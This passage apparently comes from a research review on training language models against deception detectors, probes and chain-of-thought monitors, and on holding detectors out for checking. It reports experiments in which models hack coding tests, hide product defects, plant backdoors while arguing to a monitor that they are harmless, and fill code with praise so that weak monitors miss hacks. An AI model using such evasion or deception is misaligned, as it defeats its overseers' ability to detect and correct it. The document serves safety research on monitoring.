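The coding model that had learned to evade its monitor was a harder case. In the last case, another copy of GPT-OSS-120B worked as a customer-support agent. It had been trained first on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects, then on others that described a monitor that read its reasoning and the threat of shutdown. The model's reasoning became less open, even though none of the documents contained disguised reasoning.

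| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: answers that were hacks | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: hacks the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: false positive rate | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Support: denials of a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support: denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying these rates shows that undetected hacks fell from about 85% of the coding model's answers to 17%, and undetected denials from about 34% of cases with a defect to under 2%. Rewarding longer reasoning didn't have this effect on the coding model. The monitor still caught only 3.9% of hacks at a similar reasoning length. The restriction on private meanings mattered for the coding model too. Without it, the monitor caught more hacks, but the false positive rate rose to 20.1% and the share of correct programs was 20.7% instead of 48.6%.

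Much of the improvement came from the coding model hacking less often. When its reasoning led towards a real solution, it usually produced one, because it already had the ability to do so. We can judge whether the reasoning became more revealing only from the remaining hacks, and the monitor still missed most of those.

The customer-support result is the best evidence here on deception, but the reward doesn't directly favour honesty. If the agent reasons that a defective product has no defect and tells the customer the same, the reasoning predicts the output very well even though both are false. Anwar and colleagues note that their theory covers properties of the output and may not apply to properties of the model itself, such as whether it knows it is being tested. Strategic deception depends on what a model believes, so it may often fall outside the theory.

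The mutual-information reward is also relevant to non-semantic signals because it is a structural signal, though not a deception detector. It is calculated from token probabilities alone and measures how much the output depends on the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested whether a model would exploit it by training GPT-OSS-120B on science questions for 500 steps, in some runs with a prompt that explained what the grader rewarded. One such prompt raised the share of responses that stated the answer at least twice in the reasoning from 3.8% to 55.1%. The measured mutual information was 26% higher than with the standard prompt, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful difference. Open attempts to exploit the reward stayed at about 1% of responses. The structural signal therefore held up under moderate pressure in this test, though there was some sign that the model had begun to write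 for the grader.

Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the repairs would last through further training or against a model that adapts to them.

### Comparing the two kinds of detector under equal pressure

A fair comparison would put a content-based and a non-semantic detector of equal starting accuracy under equal training pressure.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses two language-model monitors and an activation probe to predict, from partial reasoning, whether a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model will give an unsafe response. On one set of harmful requests, training with a mutual-information reward raised balanced accuracy from 63.8% to 74.6% for the stronger monitor and from 71.4% to 80.2% for the probe. The probe was more accurate before and after training, and both detectors also improved on two other sets. This only partly answers the question, because neither detector was used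 in training and they predicted unsafe responses rather than lies.

Wong and colleagues' biography experiments used both a probe and a language model in training, and the language model worked far better. But the probe was weak from the start, and the language model read the finished text instead of the reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about which kind of signal works better in training.

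Detection rates from separate experiments don't show which detector is better, because the monitors and probes were tested on different models, tasks and penalties. One monitor caught 1.4% of hacks, a worse rate than most of the probes had, but the researchers had chosen the model it monitored for its evasiveness. The experiments do show that both a content-based monitor and a probe can fail when training rewards evasion more than honesty. Both can also lose accuracy in training that doesn't target them, as Cooney and colleagues found for probes on models trained to lie.

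Regardless of the rates, a content-based monitor needs a model to write down the evidence, and GPT-6 Astra writes down less of it than earlier models did. A probe can still read the activations of a model that writes almost nothing. Word statistics, perplexity and TRACE need written reasoning too when applied to the chain of thought, so the decline in written reasoning is an argument for probes but not for non-semantic detectors in general.

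## What makes a signal hard for a model to fake?

Some of the probe experiments ended in honesty and others in evasion, so the view that a detector stops working once a model trains against it can't hold equally for every signal. Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed this view in 2022, writing, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes this line in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and accepts it for today's language models. A detector's accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference between the experiments, since Wong and colleagues conclude that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting their systematic flaws.

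Four other properties might make a signal hard to fake. Hiding the signal might deprive the model of something it needs, or the model might be unable to control the signal. The detector might combine many pieces of evidence, or training might be unable to change what the detector measures.

### Cost

Suppose lying requires a model to keep track of what is true, what the user believes and which facts to leave out. A detector that reads this record should be hard to fool, because the model would lie badly without the record, whereas a model can easily fool a detector that counts exclamation marks by leaving them out. On this argument, the risk of training against a detector depends on how far the model can hide the signal without impairing its own thinking, and on how strongly the rest of training rewards the unwanted behaviour. Behaviour that earns little reward may disappear before the model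 finds a way to hide it. Resistance to being shut down would be harder to remove, because it would help with almost any goal.

The KL penalty formula makes the idea of cost more exact. Under that formula, the best model multiplies each response's original probability by $\exp\big((R - \lambda s)/\beta\big)$, where $R$ is the task reward and $s$ is the detector's score. If $\beta$ is large, so that the model barely moves, the average score of its lies changes by about

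$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}(R, s) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(s)\Big]$$

with the covariance and variance taken over the original model's lies. The score falls unless $\mathrm{Cov}(R,s)/\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is at least $\lambda$. This ratio is the amount of task reward that a lie loses, on average, for each point it takes off its score. If the ratio is 0.2, a penalty of 0.1 per point won't push the score down, but a penalty of 0.5 will. A stronger penalty also makes honesty more attractive by comparison, so the formula doesn't settle whether the lying stops.

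A signal that is hard to erase can still be easy to disguise. In *Toy model of activation obfuscation*, a network had to keep using a quantity that a linear probe was trained to read at one layer. The researcher penalised the network when the probe could read the quantity, and retrained the probe every two steps. The network learned its task anyway. A new probe at that layer could barely detect the quantity, with an AUROC of 0.62, though probes at later layers could read it again. The task required the information, but not in a form that a linear probe could read. Penalising probes at several layers made it harder for the network to hide the quantity and still do the task. The network was tiny, processed no text, and could not succeed without hiding the quantity, so the result shows only that such disguise is possible.

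Style is probably the easiest non-semantic signal to change. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can rewrite lies so that a text-based deception classifier classifies them as truthful, without changing their meaning.

A model can probably also fake entropy without losing much task reward. A lie rarely needs unusual words, so a model's more surprising lies are unlikely to earn more reward than its predictable ones. The experiments with confidence rewards are consistent with this, since training made a model more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

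Reasoning effort is a less obvious case, because TRACE flags responses that take too little of it. To evade TRACE, a hacking model would have to make its answer depend on reasoning that it doesn't need. Ordinary rewards do almost nothing to discourage this, since a hack that takes 1,000 words earns as much reward as one that takes 100, unless the developer also penalises length. TRACE may hold up because models seldom produce such responses by chance, but that protects it less well than a loss of reward would.

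A detector could instead treat high effort as a sign of lying, as some psychologists do with people. That signal would be hard to hide only as long as lying takes the model a lot of effort, and GPT-6 Astra can already do a lot of reasoning without writing anything down.

How hard an activation probe is to fool depends on what information it uses. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. Filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as revealing instructions or reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 percentage points. To the extent that a probe relies on such text, it is only as hard to fool as the text is to fake. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also reports that models that evaded fixed harmfulness probes kept nearly all of their performance on tests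 of knowledge, maths and following instructions.

The argument that evading a monitor would hurt a model's performance may be strongest for content-based monitors. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, the model can't leave out the reasoning and still succeed. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) doesn't require the reasoning to be a complete and accurate record of how the model reached its answer. The monitor can fail if the model writes no reasoning, or if it writes reasoning in a form that the monitor can't understand. The second failure is the same problem as in the toy network, which needed the information but not in a readable form.

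Developers may be able to make a signal harder to fake. Anwar and colleagues report that rewarding informative reasoning also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. A model trained this way should lose more performance by leaving its reasoning out, although they didn't test that directly.

### Control

A model would need some control over its own activations to hide a lie from a probe on purpose. Researchers test for this with neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience. People can learn to regulate their own brain activity, even the firing of a single neuron, when a screen shows them a score computed from that activity. For language models, a program computes a score from the model's activations on a sentence and reports it in the next message. The model has to push the score in a given direction over many turns, while its weights stay fixed.

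*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) reported that models could control their own activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, objected that the models had been free to choose their words, so a model could raise a morality score by writing a kind sentence, without any access to its activations. Aoki and colleagues therefore had four Llama and Qwen models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. In their main example, the score from a probe for positive sentiment drifted upwards whether the feedback rewarded positive sentiment, rewarded negative sentiment or was random. Any differences between these conditions were small and varied across models and datasets.

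Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, ran a larger test with ten open-weight models. They compared scores under real and random feedback, once with an instruction to maximise the score and once with an instruction to minimise it:

$$\text{control} = (\text{real} - \text{random})_{\max} - (\text{real} - \text{random})_{\min}$$

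If real feedback raises the score by 3 points under both instructions, the control is zero.

When the models wrote their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points on a scale where nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a range of 100. But other models of similar skill could move Gemma's scores about as far by writing sentences for it. When the sentence was fixed, seven of the ten models showed no control over their scores, and the other three moved theirs by at most about 2 points. Baldelli and colleagues also used sentences that a safety monitor would flag, such as a deceptive answer. None of the eight models tested this way learned to lower the monitor's score, though one could raise it.

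These models had 9 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may have more control. Baldelli and colleagues also cite a study in which models weakened the trace of a concept in their activations when told not to think about it, so the result depends partly on the task.

A signal that the model can't control is useful against deliberate concealment, because a model that decides to deceive a user can't also decide to have honest-looking activations. But training could produce such activations without the model deciding anything. A farmer who breeds from the best milkers will end up with a herd that gives more milk, even though no cow can choose to give more. Policy gradients similarly make responses that happen to earn more reward more common.

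The variance in the formula above measures how much variation in the score training can select from. Suppose the scores of a model's lies follow a normal distribution with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, while honest answers average 3. If lowering the score doesn't reduce task reward, a penalty with $\lambda/\beta = 3$ moves the average of the lies by $3 \times 1^2$, from 6 to 3. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same penalty moves it by only 0.03. A signal that varies little between lies is therefore hard to select against, at least until other changes to the weights create more variation. To predict what training would do, researchers would have to measure this variation, which the neurofeedback tests weren't designed to do.

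*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* points out that neurofeedback in neuroscience usually takes hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in the connections between neurons. The equivalent in a language model is a change to the weights, which the experiments did not allow. Baldelli and colleagues also note that fine-tuning can teach models to evade activation monitors. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found such evasion in a coding environment where hard-coding the tests arose naturally, whereas earlier studies had directly rewarded models for harmful output.

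### Breadth

A broad detector combines many pieces of evidence, which can come from different parts of a response. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) stress-tested probes by rewarding models for evading them. Some monitors that assess a response as a whole kept working, while monitors that average over its tokens failed. Entropy and perplexity detectors usually average over tokens too, but the study tested only activation monitors.

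The evidence can also come from different directions in a model's activations. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, estimated how many directions carry information about deception. They had Qwen2.5 models, and versions that the company DeepSeek had tuned for reasoning, argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. They trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of argument apart, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. For a probe with weights $w$, the removal step is

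$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

With $w = (1, 0)$, the vector $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$, so the component this probe measures is now zero. Repeating these steps yielded about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Some directions may track side effects of defending a wrong answer, such as weaker evidence or more forceful language, so the larger models don't necessarily contain 100 separate representations of lying. Boxo and colleagues also doubt that asking models for incorrect arguments captures true deception.

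This redundancy could help the developer because if a penalty spoils one probe, others may still work, and the developer can keep some of them out of training. Boxo argues elsewhere that hiding many features at once seems difficult, especially if the overseer hasn't chosen in advance which ones to look at. In a comment on *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 post, a reader similarly argues that training on one probe may make it useless without spoiling probes uncorrelated with it.

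But redundancy could also help a model evade the detector. If 100 directions carry the same information and any one of them is enough, the model could lose the direction that a probe reads without performing worse. Its performance would suffer only if it lost all 100. Since Boxo and colleagues found more directions in the larger models, a single probe may also cover a smaller share of the evidence as models grow.

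The evidence on training against several probes at once is mixed. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, increasing the number of probes at a layer from 1 to 64 made little difference to harmfulness. Using more probes per layer may have improved honesty. Qwen3-14B's honesty score on MASK rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe at each of 16 layers, and to 0.75 with several at each layer. But the researchers scored only 100 MASK prompts and used the results to choose the best version from each training run, so the gap between 0.63 and 0.75 could be partly luck.

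### Isolation

Training can't directly corrupt a detector's reading if the learning signal can't change what the detector reads. Byrnes gives the example of compassion, in which people feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Byrnes infers that the brain's innate reward system responds to beliefs, which are learned. The brain therefore trains on a signal from its own internal states, much as a model does when a developer includes a probe's score in its reward.

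According to Byrnes, this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. In his simplified model, desires are a linear function of beliefs. If a vector $b$ represents what a person believes about a plan, the plan's appeal is $v \cdot b$, where the weights $v$ represent desires. Experience corrects $b$ when predictions turn out wrong, while reward changes $v$:

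$$b \;\rightarrow\; \text{detector} \;\rightarrow\; \text{reward} \;\rightarrow\; v$$

There is no arrow from the reward back to $b$, the belief that a plan is deceptive. As Byrnes puts it, "The loop doesn't close." Reward can make a deceptive plan less appealing, but it doesn't directly change that belief.

Language models have no such division, because training updates the same weights that produce the activations. Byrnes therefore thinks the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a bad idea for them, unless researchers come to understand models well enough to detect any problematic thought. One reader suggested gradient routing, which restricts an update to chosen parameters, so that rewards from a detector would change only the parameters responsible for desires. But the reader acknowledged that such parameters may not exist, and that creating them might make the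 model less capable.

Isolation also leaves a gap, which Byrnes described in an addition to the post on 13 February 2026. If the system happens to find a deceptive plan that the detector misses, reward will make it repeat that plan. Reward can't directly create such a plan among the beliefs, but it can select one already there or reach one through a series of partly rewarded steps. The same gap let some models evade the probe in the DolusChat experiment, even though training couldn't alter the activations that the probe read.

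Several non-semantic detectors are well isolated in this sense:

| Detector | Can training change the score of a fixed text? |
|---|---|
| Word count | No |
| Perplexity under a separate, fixed model | No |
| Average probability under the model in training | Yes |
| TRACE | Yes, because the model in training gives the early answers |
| Probe on the model in training | Yes |
| Probe on a frozen copy | No |

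Word counts are perfectly isolated, yet they are among the easiest signals to change, since a model can simply choose other words.

### Does it help to keep updating the detector?

Isolation keeps the detector's input fixed. A developer can instead let the model's activations change and update the detector to match. This worked in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, probably because updating the detector removed the easiest way to lower the score, so that behaving better became easier than continuing to evade.

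After the honesty training, new probes still separated honest answers from instructed lies, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. On MASK, new probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72, but this weakness mostly predated the training, since a probe on the original model had scored 0.73. The honesty training lasted only 30 steps, and longer training might have given the model time to find other ways to evade the probes. The toy network did evade a probe that its designer kept retraining, though it had no better behaviour to switch to.

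Updating a monitor also requires the right examples. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) reports that refitting monitors on known cases of evasion restored nearly all of their lost ability to detect it, while refitting them on ordinary activations restored little. A developer would therefore have to identify cases of evasion before refitting the monitor on them.

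Adversarial training deliberately produces cases that a monitor misses. In *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade*, Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026) trained one model to conceal scheming (roughly, pursuing a hidden goal), then trained a monitor to detect the cases it had missed. The monitor is content-based, since it reads a transcript of an agent's conversation and actions and scores it from 0 (benign) to 10 (egregious scheming).

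After training against one opponent, the monitor was much harder for other companies' leading models to deceive. It also became modestly better at detecting scheming in general, even on data unlike its training data.

In *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026), the safety organisation Apollo Research expected this kind of training to scale well because developers can generate almost unlimited examples, run many rounds between monitor and opponent, and measure progress with a single number. But that number depends heavily on the test cases. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them.

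Updating a non-semantic detector probably helps less than updating a language model monitor or a probe. A monitor can learn to look for new kinds of evidence in a transcript, and a refitted probe can use a different direction in the activations, but a detector based on average entropy has only a threshold to adjust. If training has given honest and deceptive responses the same distribution of average entropy, no threshold will separate them.

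Merkelbach and Hobbhahn also did not test what would happen if a model kept training against the improved monitor. The models in their final test were told to deceive the monitor but had not been trained against it. A developer who put the monitor's score into the reward would be training the model while updating the monitor, and the outcome would depend on which improved faster.

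## Should a detector be used in training or kept for checking?

A developer with a good lie detector can add its score to the reward, which may make the model more honest, or keep the detector out of training and use it to check the result. Researchers disagree about how to divide detectors between these two uses. Their debate has focused on probes and chain-of-thought monitors, with little discussion of distributional or structural signals.

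### The dispute over interpretability in training

Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training against a detector favours aligned thoughts to some extent, but also favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned this into a rule in 2025 and called breaking it "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the rule, which lets developers train on a model's final output, but never on how the model produced it or on the tools for analysing that process. Developers most need those tools to detect misbehaviour, and training on them would stop the tools from serving that purpose.

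In February 2026, critics attacked Goodfire for investing in training on model internals. The company had used rewards from a probe to reduce hallucinations. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all alignment training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. A human rater's approval of an answer is one such proxy. Nanda sees no basic reason why training on behaviour should be fine and training on internals forbidden, and thinks experiments have to settle the matter. Internals might also reveal what outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

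Nanda adds that gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution. The probe has to be very robust if a model can do well at its task only by breaking the probe. If the model could also do well by behaving as intended, breaking the probe only has to be harder than behaving as intended. The experiments with probe rewards mostly fit this argument, since the good results came where a good answer was easy to find and highly rewarded.

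Bronson Schoen objected in a comment that the central issue is keeping a detector out of training. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the internals, but one who trains on the internals has nothing further upstream to check. Schoen also expects companies to treat any useful technique as safe until somebody proves that it causes evasion, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

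Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools. Non-linear probes might still work when linear ones fail, and a probe for one concept might still work after a model is trained against a probe for another. Nanda also doesn't trust any current lie detector, so he doubts that developers would lose much ability to audit models by training against one. But a detector that is too unreliable for audits is also a poor source of rewards, so its unreliability is not a reason to train on it.

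Kokotajlo takes a position between these two. He sees no strong principle that permits training on behaviour but forbids training on the chain of thought. But he insists that developers keep at least one test out of training, and train on nothing "remotely similar" to it, so that they can argue the model hasn't learned to fool it. He would prefer to keep the chain of thought for this purpose, ideally alongside other tests.

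### The case for training on some proxies

Kokotajlo was commenting on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an April 2026 post that favours training on some proxies and holding out others. The post points out that developers already train on a judge's ratings of a model's answers, and says current models are fairly well aligned as a result.

The post also cites an Anthropic experiment with content-based monitors. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plant backdoors in code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used that reasoning to argue that the backdoor was harmless. Reasoning no longer helped the model succeed when it faced both monitors at once. This suggests that a varied set of monitors is harder to evade than any one of them, though the model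 might have learned to evade both with longer training.

The post also suggests doing something more specific than penalising a flagged response. A language model could describe what went wrong in general terms, and the developer could turn the description into a written principle and train the model to follow it. Ideally, the principle would also cover lies that the detector misses.

The post also suggests that with enough variety it might be acceptable to train on every available detector. One commenter objected that developers need a held-out test to learn whether the training had produced good behaviour or hidden bad behaviour, so they should give it up only in an emergency. The post's author answered that parents rarely avoid teaching children how to behave in some situations just to have a test left over. The analogy is weak because parents see their children in many situations they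 never prepared them for, which serve as held-out tests.

### Are probes safer to train on than chain-of-thought monitors?

A July 2026 post on the same dispute goes further, arguing that probes are better training signals than chain-of-thought monitors. If a penalty drives some computation out of the written reasoning, no chain-of-thought monitor can recover it. A developer who trains against some probes can hold back others that use different layers or training data, and can fit new ones after training. People can also read the chain of thought directly but not activations, so a probe penalty should hinder human auditors less.

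Some results support the claim about new probes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, new linear probes on the trained models detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two original models. The trained models could still be probed even though the researchers refitted probes during training, which Nanda had worried would make a model impossible to probe.

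However, fitting a new probe requires examples of the behaviour it should detect. In Taufeeque and colleagues' coding environment, models learned to hard-code the tests. Even without a probe penalty, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, including for probes fitted after training. A new probe trained on examples of that hack scored 1.00. New probes may therefore work well for a known kind of misbehaviour but fail for one the developer hasn't thought of.

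A model can also learn to evade probes only when a trigger is present. In *Neural Chameleons* (2025), models that had learned to do this for harmless topics also evaded safety probes that researchers later fitted without the trigger. Fitting new probes therefore does not guarantee detection.

The plan also assumes that training against probes leaves the chain-of-thought monitor intact. *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a July 2026 study from Aether Research, tested this kind of assumption on reward hacking. Qwen3-8B could earn the task reward by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. In each run, the researchers penalised the model using one detector and tracked how the others performed. The detectors were a weak language-model monitor (Claude Haiku 3) and a strong one (DeepSeek-chat), each with and without access to Qwen's reasoning, and two probes on a frozen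 copy of Qwen.

The study distinguishes evasion, in which hacks get lower scores, from degradation, in which the detector becomes worse at telling hacks from honest work. The researchers measure degradation as a fall in

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{hack}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sigma}$$

where each $\mu$ is an average score and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0 means the detector is guessing. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a value of 1.25 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81.

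Training against a weak monitor seemed to degrade the probes. Training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. This weakens the case for training against probes and checking with the chain of thought, although the estimates are very uncertain and come from one model in one environment. Training against the strong monitor, however, made most of the other detectors more accurate. Held-out detectors seemed to be evaded more than degraded, so resetting their thresholds after training could restore much of their value.

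In one run against a weak monitor, the model began to declare, hundreds of times, that its code was perfect and excellent. This made the weak monitors miss the hacks completely. The strong monitor with access to the reasoning still gave the hacks high scores, but it also began to give honest code high scores, probably because that code contained similar claims. Its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.81. Both probes ended at chance because they flagged everything as suspicious. A developer who had trained against the weak monitor and saved the two probes for the final check would have had no working check left.

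Correlated failures greatly reduce the value of a second detector. Suppose that two detectors each miss 10% of deceptive models. If the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$0.1^2 + \rho \times 0.1 \times 0.9$$

If two detectors each miss 10% of deceptive responses, both miss the same response 1% of the time when their misses are independent, but 5.5% of the time when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. A developer has to compare the detectors' mistakes to find this correlation, because comparing their weights won't reveal it. Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on separate samples and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between their weights, where 1 would mean identical directions, but probes that point in different directions can still fail on the same sentence.

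### Validating with a detector

Selecting models with a held-out detector also creates some pressure towards models that evade it, but Matt MacDermott argued in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (March 2025) that selection isn't just a weaker form of training. He imagines two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker and test for one with the same sentence. Alice asks strangers in the street to translate it, and the first person who can really does speak French. Bob puts the sentence and the prize on a poster, and the first passer-by gets a translation from ChatGPT.

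Suppose that 20% of training runs produce an honest model, and that the detector passes every honest model and catches 90% of deceptive ones. If the developer uses the detector only for checking, 20 honest and 8 deceptive models pass out of 100 runs, so a model that passes has a 71% chance of being honest (20/28). If the developer trains against the detector instead, and every deceptive model learns to pass without any more models becoming honest, all 100 pass and the chance is only 20%. The table shows other cases.

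| Use of the detector, per 100 runs | Honest models that pass | Deceptive models that pass | Chance that a pass is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking only | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| Checking with two detectors, independent misses | 20 | 0.8 | 96% |
| Checking with two detectors, correlation 0.5 | 20 | 4.4 | 82% |
| Training, no more models become honest | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Training, half the models become honest | 50 | 50 | 50% |
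| Training, 80% of models become honest | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The last row illustrates the main point of a reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*. By Bayes' rule, if a share $h$ of runs yields honest models, the odds that a passing model is honest are

$$\frac{h}{1-h} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{deceptive})}$$

Training on the detector tends to lower the second factor, but it can raise the first. In the example, even if training makes the detector useless, training on it is the better choice if more than 71% of runs yield honest models. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that training on a detector with a high true positive rate can sometimes achieve this.

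Checking also costs more, because only 28% of runs pass in the example and a developer therefore needs 3.6 runs on average. The first three runs all fail 37% of the time ($0.72^3$), and a company that can't afford a fourth may release a model that failed. MacDermott also concedes that checking achieves little if honest models are very rare and the detector is poor. If 1% of runs yield an honest model and honest models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being honest.

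The 71% depends on the runs being independent, an assumption questioned in both posts or by their readers. At the opposite extreme, the developer has one recipe, with a 20% chance that it yields only honest models and an 80% chance that it yields only deceptive ones. A failure on the first run would prove that the recipe yields deceptive models, since honest models always pass. If the developer keeps trying anyway, a deceptive model will pass after ten runs on average. Retrying until a model passes would therefore yield an honest model only 20% of the time, the same as with no detector.

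Changing the recipe between runs is closer to training against the detector. The developer keeps the changes that help models pass, and some of those changes may only hide deception. MacDermott accepts that people use validation scores this way, but notes that this causes much less overfitting than training does. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares repeated rounds of training on interpretability to natural selection, because behaviour that the tools miss accumulates from round to round. Repeatedly selecting recipes should have the same effect more slowly. If it raised the share of deceptive models that pass from 10% to 30%, a model that passed in the example would have only a 45% chance of not being deceptive.

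Beren Millidge, whom the April post quotes, treats this as the statistical problem of multiple comparisons. If ten models are all deceptive and the detector has a 10% chance of missing each one, at least one passes 65% of the time. He suggests checking models more strictly if they have gone through more rounds of adjustment. He also suggests keeping some interpretability tools that developers never train on, and abandoning the whole process if any of those tools raises an alarm.

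### A practical test

These arguments suggest that the developer should decide before the main training run whether to train on a detector and which signals to hold out for checking. Training on a detector makes sense only if the model can easily find an honest response and that response earns more reward than evasion. For lies that people can label, a reasonable choice is a probe on a frozen copy of the model, or a strong monitor of the output. The best signals to hold out use different input from the training detector and miss different kinds of lies. Candidates are a chain-of-thought monitor and new probes that are fitted after training ends, using kinds of lies that played no part in it. Another probe for the same concept isn't enough by itself.

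Word counts and average entropy are too easy to change to be good training signals, but they could serve as extra held-out checks if they detect the lies in question. The Aether study covered only probes and language-model monitors, so a developer would have to measure whether a statistical signal or TRACE stays accurate when training targets something else. The developer would also have to test that held-out signals stay out of the reward, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally exposed models' reasoning to graders.

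A small trial run can show whether the held-out detectors fail together with the training detector. The developer trains a copy of the model in a setting that makes evasion likely, for example with a tempting loophole and a weak penalty. The Aether researchers lowered their penalty in some runs to make evasion more likely. If the held-out detectors can't catch the resulting model's lies or hacks, they aren't an independent check, and the developer needs others before starting the main run.

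Before and after the main run, the developer should measure how often the model lies on tasks where known facts settle the question, and how well it does its work. For every detector, the important figures are the AUROC and the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, with both the old threshold and a new one. For the chain of thought, *Monitoring Monitorability* offers an evaluation suite that has detected simple models trained to obscure their reasoning. The developer should take the same measurements on a copy trained without the penalty. The sample of lies must also be large enough, because a true positive rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 known lies and about 25 with 10.

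| Lies on tasks with known facts | Held-out detectors | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | As accurate as on the copy trained without the penalty | Continue |
| Fewer | Clearly less accurate than on that copy | Pause, and examine the lies that they miss |
| As many as before, while the training detector's score falls | Any result | Stop, because the model is evading the detector |
| Almost none | More alarms than before on other tasks | Stop, and check those alarms by hand |

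In the last case, where few lies remain, the developer can test the detectors on lies from the rehearsal, though these may differ from any the final model would tell.

The Aether study found that detectors tend to degrade gradually, so a few checks during training can catch the problem earlier than one at the end. But each time the developer adjusts the training in response to a check, the held-out detector becomes a little less independent. The developer can limit this by deciding beforehand which results will stop the run, and by saving at least one detector for a single use on the finished model. If that detector flags clearly more responses than its false positive rate predicts, and a review confirms that they are lies, the developer should discard the model and find a new final check before trying again.
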